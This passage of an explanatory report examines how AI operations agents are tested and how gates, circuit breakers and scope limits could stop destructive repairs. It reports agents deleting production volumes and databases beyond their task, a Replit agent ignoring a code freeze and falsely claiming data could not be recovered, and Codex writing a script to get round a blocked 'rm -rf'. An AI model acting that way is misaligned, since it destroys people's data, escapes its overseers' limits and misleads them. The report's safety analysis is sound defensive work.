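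None of the agents in SRE-Marathon attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the application's namespace or reading protected secrets. This is weak evidence of restraint, because their 19 tools let them restart, roll back, scale and reconfigure services but not delete a namespace or a disk. Tian and colleagues had also disabled the command line in Codex and Claude Code. The agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club had a direct way to delete production data, and SRE-Marathon can't show whether its agents would have used one after several failed repairs.

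### Lighter loads and stronger models

SRE-Marathon is harsher than ordinary operations in some respects. Tian and colleagues chose the density of faults to stress agents, not to match a typical hour. An agent gets no credit for a repair that takes effect after the fault's few minutes have passed. A diagnosis also counts as wrong if it names the right cause in unrecognized words.

They ran ReAct with Kimi K2.5 under gentler conditions, with five or ten faults that stayed until the end of the run.

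| Faults per run | Correlated | Located | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 10 | 72.8% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| About 60 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% |

With five faults, the agent repaired far more faults than it located, as STRATUS did on SREGym. In the full marathon, it located more than it repaired. Extra time and fewer distractions seem to let an agent find a repair by chance, but other conditions also differed between these runs, so the table can't isolate the effect of load. With ten faults, the most common outcome, at 56% of faults, was that the agent acted on the faulty service but didn't repair it.

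Both models were inexpensive, and each run cost less than $8. Tian and colleagues justify this choice by pointing to the large volume of alerts that operations teams process every day. But it makes the scores weak evidence of what the best models could do.

*Incident-Arena*, an October 2026 benchmark, tests agents on 20 realistic repair tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the best result, 65%, at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. That is much higher than the repair rates in SRE-Marathon, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Across 3,000 runs, common failures included repairs that did not last, agents that declared success too early, and actions that the agent was not permitted to take. An agent can make any of these mistakes even after finding the right cause.

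### What the known deletions had in common

The public accidents give another reason to doubt that better diagnosis would be enough. At PocketOS, the credential mismatch seems to have been real. At DataTalks.Club, the agent was right that an accidental second copy of the platform existed. Either agent might have done well on a test that scored only the diagnosis, because its mistake came later, when it misjudged what a command would delete. Replit's agent may have misread its empty query results, but its instructions prohibited any changes. Nobody outside Amazon knows what the agent had diagnosed in the Cost Explorer outage.

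This small sample may be misleading, because a deletion based on a wrong diagnosis can look like a successful reset, and people may be less likely to recognize it as an accident and report it. Still, better diagnosis would have prevented few of these deletions unless it included an accurate prediction of what the proposed repair would remove, which neither SREGym nor SRE-Marathon scores.

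## Whether software can tell a safe repair from a dangerous one

If an agent can't reliably predict what its repair will break, software outside the agent might be able to. Two research groups published such tools in 2026. Each takes a diagnosis and some proposed repairs, estimates how much harm each repair could do, and then either runs one or leaves the decision to a person. The estimates cover *blast radius*, meaning how much of a system a repair can harm, and *reversibility*, meaning how likely it is that someone can undo the repair, and how quickly.

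### How GuardedAct scores a repair

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes GuardedAct, in which a language model reads the diagnosis and proposes repairs of five types: restarting a service, draining it, shifting traffic, limiting the request rate and rolling back a configuration. GuardedAct tries each proposal on a simulated copy of the system, in which simple stand-ins replace the real services. The simulation replays five minutes of recent performance data and estimates how the repair's effects would spread over 60 seconds.

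The blast radius of a repair is

*B* = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three links of the target on a map of service dependencies. The weight *w* is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and *p* is the share of the simulated minute in which the service runs badly. A service runs badly if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points or its 99th-percentile response time rises by more than 50%.

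Suppose restarting the invented shop's checkout disturbs the website (weight 1) for 12 seconds, or 0.2 minutes, and the stock service (weight 0.5) for 30 seconds, or 0.5 minutes. The blast radius is then 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.45.

GuardedAct combines this figure with a fixed reversibility score, *r*, for each type of repair:

*RC* = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*RC* stands for rollback confidence, and *B*max is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident. A repair runs without a person's approval if its *RC* is at least 0.6, a threshold the operator can change. A restart has an *r* of 0.10. If it has the largest blast radius of the proposed repairs, its *RC* is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, and a person decides whether to run it. If its blast radius is 0.4 of the largest, its *RC* is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and it runs without approval.

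The same arithmetic gives the limit for each type of repair.

| Repair | *r* | Runs alone if its blast radius is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | Any size |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |

Under GuardedAct, a configuration rollback always runs, because its score can't fall below 0.90 whatever the simulation predicts. That would have worked for the shop, which only needed its old port number back. But the safety of a rollback depends on what else is happening. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) notes that returning a program to an earlier version is generally safe, but may not be while the service is receiving a new configuration. Google's own risk checks, as Papapanagiotou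 and colleagues describe them, take account of deployments in progress, other incidents and the time of day. GuardedAct's *r* is fixed, so only the simulation could account for these conditions, and its prediction can't stop a configuration rollback.

### A score that depends on the other proposals

Because *B*max comes from the current list of proposals, the score measures only how mild a repair is compared with the alternatives. Suppose the language model proposes restarting the shop's database, with a blast radius of 2.0, and its checkout, with a blast radius of 0.8. The checkout restart scores 0.64 and runs, while the database restart is sent to a person. If both blast radii were ten times as large, the scores would be the same, and GuardedAct would run the checkout restart with a blast radius of 8.0, four times that of the database restart it sent to a person in the first case.

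A repair's score also depends on what else is proposed. If the checkout restart had been the model's only proposal, it would have had the largest blast radius by default, scored 0.10 and gone to a person. Adding a more dangerous proposal to the list is enough to get the restart approved.

Cai and colleagues have a measure that doesn't depend on the list. They label each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing its blast radius with those from 50 past incidents. Their published decision rule doesn't use this label. Also requiring a low or medium label would fix much of the problem.

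### What the 500 trials measured

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a social-network application with 30 pods. They injected each of five faults, including a memory leak and an invalid setting, 100 times. *Collateral damage* is the share of previously unaffected services that got worse after the repair.

| | Language model alone | Fixed runbook | Model limited to the five repair types | GuardedAct |
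|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials that recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average time to recover | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions handed over | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.0% |

More than half of the improvement over the ungated model came from the short list of repair types, before GuardedAct simulated anything. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, found a larger effect in a similar test. Agents with unrestricted tools caused sustained harm in 90% of 30 incidents, while agents limited to seven types of action, with software checking each action first, caused no sustained harm in another 30. Both studies used models at about the level of GPT-4, so current models might do less damage without such limits.

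The simulation and the threshold account for the rest of the improvement, but how much each contributed is unclear. Cai and colleagues report that removing the threshold lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points because dangerous repairs went ahead. Yet when they lowered the threshold from 0.6 to 0.3, which sent only about 5% of actions to a person, recovery rose to 94%. Stopping so few actions could hardly account for a difference of 14 to 20 points.

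The test system was also small. In records from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, Bindschaedler found that restarting one service affected a median of eight services and a maximum of 177. A simulation of a system that large would include many more links between services, any of which could be modeled incorrectly.

None of GuardedAct's five repair types deletes stored data, and collateral damage counts only slow responses and errors. The trials therefore can't show whether GuardedAct would stop a deletion, but its formula suggests it might not. Suppose the shop added disk deletion to the list with an *r* of 0. The checkout is already failing, so deleting its disk makes no other service slower in the simulation, and the blast radius is 0. As long as some other proposal has a blast radius above 0, the deletion scores a perfect 1 and runs. Deleting an unused backup would get the same score.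 GuardedAct multiplies the two risks, so when one is zero the other has no effect.

### Separate limits on each risk

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, keep the risks apart. Their system gives each proposed repair three figures, and a repair that exceeds the limit on any of them is out:

- *Blast radius* estimates how far the effects would spread through the services that depend on one another.
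- *Irreversibility* is 1 minus the predicted chance of a successful rollback.
- *Uncertainty* is how much five separately trained models disagree about the outcome.

Dai and colleagues illustrate the reason with two repairs that each have a 70% chance of success. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25. Clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies that speeds up a service) has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. A system that compared repairs only by their odds of success would treat the two as equal, although a failed database restart could disrupt most of the application.

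In one of their test cases, a network fault cuts off a payment service. A restart is the repair that best matches the fault, and it scores 0.52 for blast radius, 0.59 for irreversibility and 0.38 for uncertainty. The limit on irreversibility in this situation is 0.55, so the system rejects the restart and drains the service's connections instead. The incident ends in 52 seconds. The restart's three scores average about 0.50, which might have looked acceptable. Bilal and colleagues propose a weighted sum of blast radius, novelty and missing test coverage, which can also hide a high score for one risk behind low scores for the others.

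Separate limits would also catch the shop's disk deletion. Its irreversibility would be close to 1 no matter how little traffic the disk carried, provided the model that estimates it had learned that a deleted disk can't be recovered.

The system doesn't have to choose a repair at all. It can wait for more evidence, hand over to a person or deliberately do nothing. Dai and colleagues train it on records of past decisions. It earns a point for a repair that resolves the incident, nothing for a partial repair or a hand-over, and loses points for a *false remediation*, a repair that fails or makes matters worse. The training problem is to

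maximize expected reward, subject to expected false remediation ≤ ε

where ε is a budget that the operator sets, here 10%. Whenever false remediations exceed the budget during training, the penalty for them rises. This is a *constrained Markov decision process*, a standard way to choose a series of actions under a limit.

The system first removes repairs that break a limit. It ranks the rest partly by what happened in the eight most similar past incidents, then compares the best one with handing the incident to the engineers on call. The estimated benefit of handing over rises when the service is critical or the diagnosis is doubtful, and falls when the engineers are busy.

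### Who made the successful repairs

Dai and colleagues tested their system on Train Ticket, a 41-service ticket-booking application that researchers use for experiments. They injected 11 kinds of fault and collected 8,320 decisions, keeping 15% for the final test.

| Method | False remediation | Decisions handed over | Incidents resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with no gate | 21.4% | 0% | 72.4% |
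| Fixed runbook | 18.3% | 0% | 76.1% |
| The system without its risk limits | 20.1% | 3.8% | 73.1% |
| The system with one combined risk figure | 15.2% | 15.2% | 76.9% |
| The complete system | 11.2% | 36.5% | 78.6% |

The last column includes incidents that a person resolved after a hand-over. The complete system beat the runbook by only 2.5 points, even though people took over more than a third of the decisions. If those people resolved everything they received, and the resolution and hand-over percentages have the same base, the software resolved only about 42% by itself.

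The false remediation rate is also ambiguous, because Dai and colleagues don't state its denominator. If 11.2% is a share of all decisions, including hand-overs, then at least 17.6% of the repairs the system carried out were false (11.2 ÷ 63.5). That is close to the runbook's 18.3%, and would mean that the system did less harm mainly by acting less often. If 11.2% is a share of the repairs carried out, the system also chose better repairs than the runbook did.

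A second comparison suggests that the choice of repairs did improve. Dai and colleagues adjusted four other methods to hand over about 34% of decisions, the same share as their own system. Their system had a false remediation rate of 11.4%, against 13.8% to 14.8% for the others. This advantage is smaller than the one over the ungated language model.

The 11.2% is also above the system's budget of 10%. Dai and colleagues say the budget is not a formal guarantee. It depends on whether the training records cover the situations that arise later, and nobody can verify that in advance.

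### Disagreement over reversibility

Both systems depend on reversibility scores, and researchers disagree on them. Cai and colleagues derived theirs from 30 recovery records they labelled by hand, and scored draining at 0.20. In the payment case, Dai and colleagues' model scored draining connections at the equivalent of 0.88. The two operations may differ in detail, but if GuardedAct's formula used 0.88, a drain would always run without human involvement.

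Restarts are also hard to classify. GuardedAct gives them its lowest score, while Bindschaedler lists them among the actions that software can safely repeat. Both can be right, because a restart permanently erases what was in the program's memory, but a second restart usually does no more harm than the first. A company has to decide whether its score should measure how easily an action can be undone or how safely it can be repeated.

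Waghmare and Sufi tried to rate 536 tools that agents use on a five-level scale from harmless to irreversible. When Sufi reviewed a sample, 75 of Sufi's 148 ratings matched the draft list and 67 were stricter. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI had suggested, so these figures do not measure accuracy. But some disagreements were substantive, such as whether an action counts as reversible if an outsider may already have seen its result, or if only someone else has the authority to undo it.

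### More hand-overs, less harm

An operator can make either system safer by sending more decisions to people. The table shows the results of the researchers' changes to the settings. The harm figures measure different things in each system, so they can be compared only within a system.

| System and setting | Handed over | Harm | Recovered or resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardedAct, threshold 0.3 | 5% | 12% | 94% |
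| GuardedAct, threshold 0.55 | 28% | Under 4% | 90% |
| GuardedAct, threshold 0.9 | 80% | Under 2% | 65% |
| Dai and colleagues, budget 20% | 18.4% | 16.2% | 76.8% |
| Dai and colleagues, budget 5% | 48.2% | 7.8% | 80.3% |

As hand-overs increased, recoveries fell with GuardedAct but rose with the other system. The likely reason is that the two studies handle the human role differently. GuardedAct's trials counted a recovery only if it came within five minutes, which leaves an engineer little time. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of how companies can deploy agents reliably, argues that a hand-over rate can't show whether a system is acceptable because it doesn't measure what happens to the cases handed over. An engineer who approves requests out of habit would make both systems look safer than they are.

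Some gates block an action without referring it to anyone. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested one on simulated customer-service agents. For each proposed action, the gate looks for a sequence of steps that would undo it, scores that sequence by its least reversible step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.80. The agents' average task scores improved in only eight of 18 combinations of model and task. Stronger models often did worse with the gate than without it. On retail tasks, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.383 to 0.173. Task scores don't measure how much harm the gate prevented, but they show that blocking everything irreversible also blocks a lot of legitimate work.

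A better threshold would depend on what a mistake costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) assigns a cost *c*ₗ to the person's time in a hand-over and a larger cost *c*w to a wrong action. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, handing over is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *c*w is greater than *c*ₗ, which means *p* is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*w. In the invented shop, where each approval costs $1,000, an agent should hand over a restart whose failure would cost $3,000 if it is less than 67% sure the restart is right, and a deletion that could cost $500,000 if it is less than 99.8% sure.

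Dai and colleagues' system also hands over fewer decisions when engineers are busier, which spares those who have no time to review them. It handed over 27.8% of decisions when engineers were working at half their capacity, but only 2.8% when they were at 80%. Engineers are often busiest during a large outage, when many alerts arrive at once and agents diagnose faults less reliably, as Clark and colleagues found with much milder noise. Dai and colleagues don't report how false remediation changes with the engineers' workload.

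### When the diagnosis is wrong

The probability in that cost model is only as reliable as the diagnosis it is based on. An agent that assigns a high probability to the shop's disk being corrupt will also assign a high probability to replacing the disk being the right repair.

GuardedAct has little protection against a wrong diagnosis. Cai and colleagues assumed in their trials that the diagnosis was good enough to identify the right service. They expect the simulation to stop many repairs that target the wrong service and have a large blast radius, but concede that one that looks safe can still run. If the agent wrongly blames the shop's refund program and proposes restarting it, the restart may well have a small enough blast radius to run, because few customers use the program, but it can't bring the checkout back. The simulation estimates what a repair would disturb, and the score doesn't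 include whether the repair would fix the fault.

Dai and colleagues did test wrong diagnoses. They replaced the true cause with a random one in some of the test incidents.

| Incidents with a random cause | False remediation | Incidents resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 78.6% |
| 10% | 12.8% | 77.1% |
| 30% | 15.1% | 74.8% |

Even when 30% of the diagnoses were wrong, the system had a lower false remediation rate than the runbook did with correct ones. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the risk limits, which reject a far-reaching or irreversible repair whatever the diagnosis. But these averages include the correctly diagnosed incidents. If the rate for those stayed at 11.2%, the rate for the misdiagnosed ones was about 24% in the last row ((15.1 − 0.7 × 11.2) ÷ 0.3) and 27% in the row above. On that assumption, a wrong diagnosis more than doubled the chance of a false remediation,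 despite the limits.

The system can probably also handle random causes more easily than real mistakes, because it uses performance data as well as the diagnosis, and a random cause will often conflict with those data. In SREGym, agents tended to choose wrong causes that fitted the symptoms, such as a memory shortage when the real fault was a password problem. The uncertainty limit may not help with such mistakes. Its five models give different answers when a fault is unlike anything in their training records, but they were all trained on the same records and may all give the same familiar wrong answer.

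The map of services can also be wrong, though GuardedAct assumes that its map is complete. Bindschaedler's software uses records of requests to work out which services a repair may touch. He found that when it sampled half the requests, only 46% of the links between services were visible. A missing link makes a repair look more contained than it is, and the software that enforces the limits can't correct the error.

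Anthropic's automatic check on Claude Code's commands ignores the agent's diagnosis. It uses a second language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools, so the agent can't persuade it with a mistaken argument for deleting a disk. Including the explanations and output made the check less accurate in Anthropic's tests. But without the output, the check can't detect a wrong diagnosis, because the logs that would reveal the mistake are there.

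In a test, the check missed 17% of 52 real commands that went beyond what the user wanted, and it blocked 0.4% of ordinary commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated a vague request as consent. In another session, it stopped Claude from killing processes on about 2,000 pods, according to Anthropic's August announcement. An operations agent that responds to an alert at night is harder to check, because there may be no user request to compare its commands with.

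When a harmless repair for the wrong fault fails, the agent may respond with a stronger action. Neither GuardedAct nor Dai and colleagues' system lists the number of failed repairs as an input. If the other evidence looks the same, a repair based on a wrong diagnosis gets the same score whether it is the first attempt or the fifth.

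## Which circuit breakers and scope limits would have stopped each incident

A company can count failed repairs with a rule outside the agent that stops its changes after a set number. Such a rule is a *circuit breaker*, and it limits how much the agent can do based on a wrong diagnosis. A *scope limit* restricts which resources and operations the agent can use, starting with its first command.

### A pattern from calls between services

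A circuit breaker protects a program from another that has stopped responding. Michael Nygard popularized the idea in his book *Release It*, according to *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website. Suppose the shop's checkout asks the payment service to charge a card and gets no answer. Each waiting request ties up memory and connections, until the checkout fails too. A breaker between the two lets requests through while it is closed, as in an electrical circuit, and counts the failures. In the article's example, five failures in a row open the breaker, and every later request gets an immediate error without reaching the payment service.

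After a set time, many breakers become *half-open*, meaning they let a few trial requests through. They close if those requests succeed and open again if one fails. AWS's *Circuit breaker pattern* adds that administrators should be able to force a breaker open or closed.

A circuit breaker for an agent has to count every attempt to fix the same fault, even when the agent tries a different operation each time. A service's breaker can count failures of one kind of request because the service sends the same kind each time. The shop's agent restarted a pod, then a deployment, then scaled the deployment to zero. Each was a first attempt at a new operation, so a breaker with a separate count for each operation would never have opened. The breaker also needs separate evidence of health, such as completed payments, before it counts an attempt as a success, because even a destructive command like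 deleting a disk usually runs without an error.

Testing whether it is safe to resume is also riskier with an agent. When a half-open breaker between services lets a trial request through, the likely harm is one more failed payment request, but an agent's trial action could delete a disk. An overloaded service can recover during a pause, but an agent that has misdiagnosed a fault as a network problem will probably make the same diagnosis five minutes later. A person should therefore decide when the agent may make changes again.

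It is safer for a circuit breaker to withdraw an agent's permission to change anything than to block particular commands, because the agent may find another way to do the same thing. Grigorev told Rootly about a Twitter post in which someone had blocked "rm -rf", a command that deletes files, and OpenAI's Codex wrote a Python script that deleted the files anyway. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* suggests that a program facing an open breaker might try a different operation that does the same job, which is sensible for a payment request but would defeat a breaker meant to stop an agent.

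### Four rules for stopping an agent

The thresholds below are examples. A *gateway* here is a program that carries out the agent's proposed changes, so the agent has no direct access to production systems.

| Breaker | Trigger | Effect | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on failed repairs | Two failed attempts to fix one fault | The agent can only read | The gateway |
| Health stop | Customers are no better off a set time after a repair | No further repairs | The gateway, using a monitor outside the affected system |
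| Limit on changes | More than ten resources changed in an hour | No further changes | The gateway or the cloud provider |
| Stop switch | A person presses it | Pending actions stop and the agent loses its permissions | The system that issues the agent's credentials |

The cap fails if the agent can reset its own count. Kubernetes' restart count goes back to zero when an agent replaces a pod, so a breaker that relied on it would start counting again after each such repair. Bilal and colleagues propose, but have not tested, a procedure for an operations agent. They say it is certain to end only if the counters never go down, every limit is finite, and a stop rule takes effect when the agent reaches a limit. They would also stop an agent whose observations keep contradicting one another. That rule could have stopped the shop's agent, which blamed the network while the refund program was connecting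 over it.

After a repair, Google's AI Operator waits for a set period. If the incident continues, it investigates again and forms a new plan. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that systems must have automatic circuit breakers and rate limits specific to agents, but they give no thresholds, so it is unclear how many times AI Operator can repeat this cycle.

A circuit breaker that stops an agent when system health worsens has to wait until the agent finishes a repair, because severity can rise partway through a successful repair, as it did with STRATUS.

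The limit on changes depends on what counts as one change. Deleting a namespace takes one request, so the gateway would have to count everything a dry run lists for removal. Even then, the limit would not stop an agent from deleting a single important disk.

Google's "Red Button" can pause the agents, block new actions, or withdraw the agents' permission to act without approval. A switch like this does nothing until someone presses it, and it covers only the credentials that the company knows the agent has.

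### The shop's crash loop with a breaker

For the crash-looping checkout, a reasonable circuit breaker would trip after two failed restarts, limit the agent to gathering evidence for five minutes, and then hand the incident to a person. A restart counts as failed as soon as the program crashes again, and as successful only after ten minutes without a crash.

| Time | The agent's action | The breaker's response |
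|---|---|---|
| 2:04 | Replaces the pod, which crashes | Counts one failed restart |
| 2:06 | Restarts the deployment, and the new pod crashes | Counts two, opens and withdraws permission to make changes |
| 2:07 | Tries to scale the deployment to zero | Refuses |
| 2:07 to 2:11 | Reads the previous log and the list of recent changes | Allows it |
| 2:11 | Sends its findings | Calls the engineer on duty |

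The sequence stops before the agent scales the deployment to zero, drains a node or deletes a volume claim. If the engineer takes ten minutes to respond, as in the earlier examples, and another minute to restore the port, the shop takes payments again at 2:22. Calling the engineer at 2:06 would end the outage five minutes sooner and save $500 at the shop's invented rate of $100 a minute, but the engineer would be woken before there was anything to read.

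The agent may still be wrong when it hands over. It could blame a network fault or corrupted data, and an engineer who had just woken up might believe it. Bilal and colleagues recommend that the engineer review a bundle instead of a chat transcript. It contains the proposed change, the conditions it depends on, the checks already completed, the plan for reversing it, and links to the evidence. In the shop's case, the list of recent changes would show that 8443 had become 8434, whatever the agent concluded.

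The cap of two restarts is a judgement about this shop. Kubernetes had already restarted the pod four times before the agent began work, so a stricter breaker could count those restarts and give the agent read-only access from the start. A cap of one would be safer in a larger shop, where restarting the deployment could replace healthy pods.

### Separate roles for diagnosis and repair

An agent that starts with read-only access can't do damage while it is still working out what is wrong. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AOI*, built a system around this idea in March. It divides the work among four agents, each a language model with its own permissions:

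- The *Observer* plans the investigation and decides what happens next, but can't run any commands.
- The *Probe* runs read-only commands, such as those that list pods or fetch logs.
- The *Executor* makes changes, and ordinary software rejects any command that doesn't match one of 47 permitted patterns. It can run a quick read-only check first.
- The *Compressor* shortens the output of the other agents' commands. The Observer sees only this shortened version.

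They tested AOI on 86 tasks from AIOpsLab, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues used for STRATUS. Thirteen of the tasks were repairs.

| Model | Agent | All tasks | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | The benchmark's own | 14.7% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | STRATUS | 43.0% | 23.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | AOI | 58.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | STRATUS | 22.1% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-14B, average of five runs | AOI | 38.6% | 23.1% |
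| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The benchmark's own | 57.0% | 76.9% |

Yang, Chen and colleagues attribute AOI's advantage over STRATUS to the separation of reading from writing. They argue that it makes the system gather evidence before changing anything, and that STRATUS sometimes damaged the system's state with premature repairs. But AOI also has a different memory and shortens its evidence, and no test removed only the separation. STRATUS already gave its diagnosis agents read-only access, so that part of the separation can't explain the difference. With GPT-4o-mini, AOI's lead on repairs was four problems out of 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired ten of the 13 in the benchmark's simpler agent, three more than AOI did with GPT-4o-mini, so the choice of model mattered at least as much as AOI's design.

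These success rates don't measure what the Executor broke along the way. The design also relies on a language model, the Observer, to judge when there is enough evidence for a repair. If the Observer wrongly concludes that a disk is corrupt, only the list of permitted commands can prevent the deletion.

Another result also suggests that better diagnosis doesn't guarantee better repairs. Extra training for the Observer raised its success rate at finding root causes from 6.7% to 16.7% on tasks not used in training. The repair success rate stayed at 14.3% because the Executor, which writes the repair commands, had received no training.

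### What each scope limit leaves open

Cloud Native Now's *From PagerDuty to ‘Agentic Ops’* suggests letting an agent restart a pod or scale a deployment but not delete a persistent volume. To protect the shop's orders, the rule would also have to bar the agent from deleting the volume claim or the namespace, since deleting either can erase the disk.

A Kubernetes role confined to one namespace keeps an agent away from other teams' programs. Inside the namespace, the role grants types of operation on types of object, so an agent that may edit a deployment to restart it may also change its image or scale it to zero. According to Kubernetes' documentation, permission to create pods also implicitly gives access to the namespace's stored passwords and volumes, because a new pod can attach them. Separate policy software, such as Kyverno or Open Policy Agent, can inspect the content of each change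 and reject dangerous ones.

Deletion protection exists at two levels in a setup like DataTalks.Club's. Terraform's "prevent_destroy" setting makes it reject any plan that would remove the marked resource. According to Terraform's documentation, this works only while the setting remains in the description of the infrastructure. An agent that can edit the description can remove the protection. The setting also has no effect on deletions made with AWS's own tools.

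AWS's deletion protection blocks any tool from deleting the database until someone turns the protection off. It covers only the database, so "terraform destroy" could still remove the cluster and the load balancers. Grigorev turned on both kinds of deletion protection after the accident and notes that anyone with access can still disable them from the command line. To prevent an agent from doing this, its role has to lack permission to modify the database, but in AWS the same permission covers resizing the database, which is a common repair.

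Short-lived tokens limit how long a leftover credential can be used. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the PocketOS agent used a long-lived token for the whole account, found on a developer's machine. AWS role credentials, by contrast, expire after 15 minutes to 12 hours. Expiry does not limit what an agent can do while a token is still valid, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

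Narrower tokens help only if they rule out the destructive action. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's ordinary tokens can cover an account, a workspace, a project or a single environment within a project. These scopes limit where a token works but not what it can do there. Crane had made the token to manage web domains. If those domains belonged to the production project, a token for that project alone might still have been able to delete its volume. Railway's Guardrails feature lets an administrator disable certain actions for other team members, but at the time of Abdelwahab's post, deletion was not one of them. The feature covered only two actions, both about opening services to the public internet.

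Railway now offers AI agents a connection that uses short-lived tokens and leaves none on disk. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent can reach. Abdelwahab writes that an agent can't "go rogue" through this connection because it offers only predefined tools. That restriction doesn't help if the agent finds another way in, as the PocketOS agent did.

Backups need their own credentials, so that whoever can delete the database can't also delete the copies. Grigorev now has AWS build a fresh database from the 2 a.m. backup every night. A program checks that it can read the new database, then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. He also exports the data to files that Terraform doesn't manage. This protects him from another "terraform destroy", and the nightly test would reveal a broken backup of the kind that GitLab discovered too late. But he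 kept everything in one AWS account, so an agent with administrator credentials for that account could still delete the database and the exported files. A deletion at 11 p.m. would also lose 21 hours of students' work, because the latest backup would be from 2 a.m.

### The four incidents against the controls

The table assumes that each control was already in place and working. Every entry is an inference from the public accounts.

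| Control | Cost Explorer | DataTalks.Club | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on failed repairs | Unknown: no record of earlier attempts | Unknown: some deletions failed, but no account says how many | Would not have helped: one request did the damage | Unknown: no record of failed repairs |
| Health stop | Unknown: the original fault is not public | Would not have helped: the platform worked until the destroy command | Would not have helped: production worked until the deletion | Unknown: the empty queries may not have been a real fault |
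| Limit on changes per hour | Unknown: depends on how the deletion ran | Would have reduced the loss: the command removed many resources | Would not have helped: the agent deleted one volume | Would not have helped: the agent changed one database |
| Stop switch | Unknown: nobody has said who was watching | Would not have helped: Grigorev was watching and agreed | Would not have helped: it took nine seconds | Would have stopped it: Lemkin had already declared a freeze |
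| Read-only role for the agent | Would have stopped it: Kiro could not have changed the system | Would have stopped it: the agent could not have run the command successfully | Would not have helped: the agent used a different credential | Would have stopped it: the agent could not have altered the database |
| Credentials confined to one environment | Unknown: it may have been the right environment | Would have stopped it: the platform was outside the task | Would have stopped it: the task was in staging | Would have stopped it: the agent was working in development |
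| Short-lived tokens | Would not have helped: AWS roles already use them | Would not have helped: the agent was using current access | Would have stopped it: the old token would have expired | Would not have helped: the agent was using current access |
| Deletion protection | Unknown: no public list of what was lost | Would have stopped it: Terraform would have rejected the plan | Would have reduced the loss: a 48-hour delay would have kept the volume | Would not have helped: the records were inside the database |
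| Backups under a separate identity | Unknown: Amazon has not said whether it had to restore data | Would have reduced the loss: no day-long wait for AWS | Would have reduced the loss: Crane's newest copy was three months old | Would have reduced the loss: Replit's rollback did |

The Cost Explorer column contains the most guesswork. If Kiro had no other credentials, a read-only role would have prevented the outage under both Amazon's version of events and the Financial Times', as relayed by The Decoder. But limiting the role to one environment might not have helped, because Kiro may have deleted the environment it was supposed to fix.

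Whether a cap on failed repairs would have stopped the agent at DataTalks.Club depends on how many deletions failed before it ran the destroy command. In Grigorev's article, the agent wrote that it could not finish deleting the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool. In the Rootly interview, he recalled that some resources would not delete cleanly, so the agent began removing them one by one, then called this "boring" and proposed the destroy command. Both accounts suggest failed attempts, so a cap might have stopped the agent there, but neither gives a number. A breaker triggered by alerts would not have tripped on these failures, because the platform was working and no alert had fired.

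A limit on the number of changes might have triggered earlier, when Terraform started to create about a hundred resources instead of five or six. It would not necessarily have prevented the deletion, because Terraform deletes resources with separate requests and the database could have been among the first deleted.

Replit is the only case here in which a circuit breaker would clearly have stopped the damage. A code freeze works like a breaker that a person has already opened. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. A switch that withdrew the agent's write access would have enforced Lemkin's instruction even if the agent ignored it. SaaStr doubted that Replit's promised planning-only mode would fully enforce a freeze.

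Separating the development and live databases would also have prevented the deletion. SaaStr reports that the app used one database for both, which Lemkin's team had not expected. Fortune (2025) quotes Masad's admission that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database". Replit now gives each app two databases and by default confines the agent to the development one. A harmful change could still reach the live database if a user published it without checking.

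Replit's backups worked too. Masad called the recovery a "one-click restore" in a post quoted by The Stack. The agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on rollback, according to SaaStr, and Lemkin's team nearly believed its false claim that the data could not be recovered. Instructions for restoring a backup should therefore come from a source other than the agent.

The PocketOS column shows how an agent can get around a limit on its own role. Even with a read-only role, the agent could have sent the deletion with the token it found. Restricting its credentials to staging would have prevented this only if the restriction covered every credential on the machine. Grigorev similarly said in the Rootly interview that an agent in development should have no path to production.

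Retry limits would have done little in these cases because the damage came from a single command, or from one the owner had accepted. They would help most when an agent builds up gradually to a deletion. The public record contains few clear examples of this, perhaps partly because such a deletion can pass for a successful reset.

### Breakers in an emergency

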